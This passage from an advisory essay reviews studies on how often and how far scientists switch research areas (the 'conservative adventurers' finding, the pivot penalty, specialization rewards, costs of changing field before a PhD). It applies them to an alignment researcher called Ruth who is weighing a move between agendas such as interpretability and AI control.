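The review isn't independent of the hot-streak study either, because it includes Liu and colleagues' data. The laureates' breadth also included other professions, music and crafts. Playing the violin doesn't involve comparing rival theories of physics. Even if breadth helped the laureates, it wouldn't follow that Ruth should read about four agendas.

### How far they move

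Studies that count how often scientists switch research areas treat every switch as equal. Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* that this is one reason earlier research disagreed. They measured separately how often scientists moved into areas new to them and how far away those areas were. Then they split each career in two and used behaviour in the earlier part to predict citations in the later part.

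Scientists who often changed topics but stayed close to their earlier work did best, with up to 19% more citations per future paper than others. Yang and colleagues call them "conservative adventurers". Their main analysis covered about 25,000 physicists, but the results also held for junior scientists and in chemistry and biomedicine.

Their analysis also helps explain why switching can look harmful. Scientists who are already successful are less likely to switch later, so those who don't switch look better in a simple comparison partly because they were already doing well. Once Yang and colleagues accounted for this, the negative relationship between frequent switching and citations disappeared in their data.

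To get better evidence of cause and effect, Yang and colleagues looked at scientists whose habits changed drastically. Those who became conservative adventurers went on to do significantly better. The team thinks such a large change was probably deliberate, but admits this is hard to prove. Some of these scientists may have changed because they found a new job or a better collaborator, which could have improved their work anyway.

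Moves far from a researcher's earlier work look much worse. Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, used the journals connected with a researcher's work to measure how far each new piece was from their earlier work. The further away it was, the less impact it tended to have. Their findings support the idea that researchers have expertise, a reputation and contacts in their old community that don't transfer to the new one.

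The pivot penalty may partly reflect what was measured. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the paper hadn't explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the result, and questioned using journals to represent fields. If people take longer to recognise newcomers' work, a move to a distant field could look worse in its first few years than it really is.

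*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* supports staying close to one's earlier work. It compares researchers with themselves at different times, so lasting differences in ability can't explain the result. When a researcher became more specialised by one standard deviation, their papers from that period received about 26% more citations. The benefit shrank over researchers' careers, but specialising never became a disadvantage. Both this result and Yang and colleagues' could be right, because someone who keeps moving between neighbouring topics may still count as a specialist.

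Changing subject can put even newcomers at a disadvantage, though they have little expertise or reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American research university. About 38% of the applicants wanted to study a different subject from their previous degree. For them, the average move lowered the chance of admission from about 15.0% to 14.2%, after allowing for grades and other differences.

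That is a small penalty, about the same as a drop of 0.06 in an applicant's grade average. The difference was larger after admission. At any given time, the average student who had changed subject was about 11% less likely to graduate than one who hadn't. Students who had changed subject published about as much as those who hadn't, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to end up among the most cited. So Xiang and colleagues found no sign that changing subject raises the chance of exceptional success.

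Xiang and colleagues don't claim that changing subject itself delayed anyone. People who like novelty may be more likely both to change subject and to leave a programme. The students had also passed an admissions process designed to pick those who would do well, so the study may understate the setback for everyone else.

Their most useful finding for Ruth is that having a recommender from the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, although this was statistically significant on only two of their three measures of distance. Alignment fellowships aren't PhD programmes, but mentors probably have the same worry about an applicant from elsewhere. A part-time SPAR project in the agenda she wants to move to would let Ruth try the work and give her a mentor who could recommend her, before she gives up her place in her current agenda.

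She could also change agendas in smaller steps. If she starts in interpretability and begins to doubt that it will be useful in time, her next project could test whether probes work as monitors for AI control. She would have to learn new assumptions, but she could keep her tools and many of her colleagues. If control suited her, she could drop the probes in a later project.
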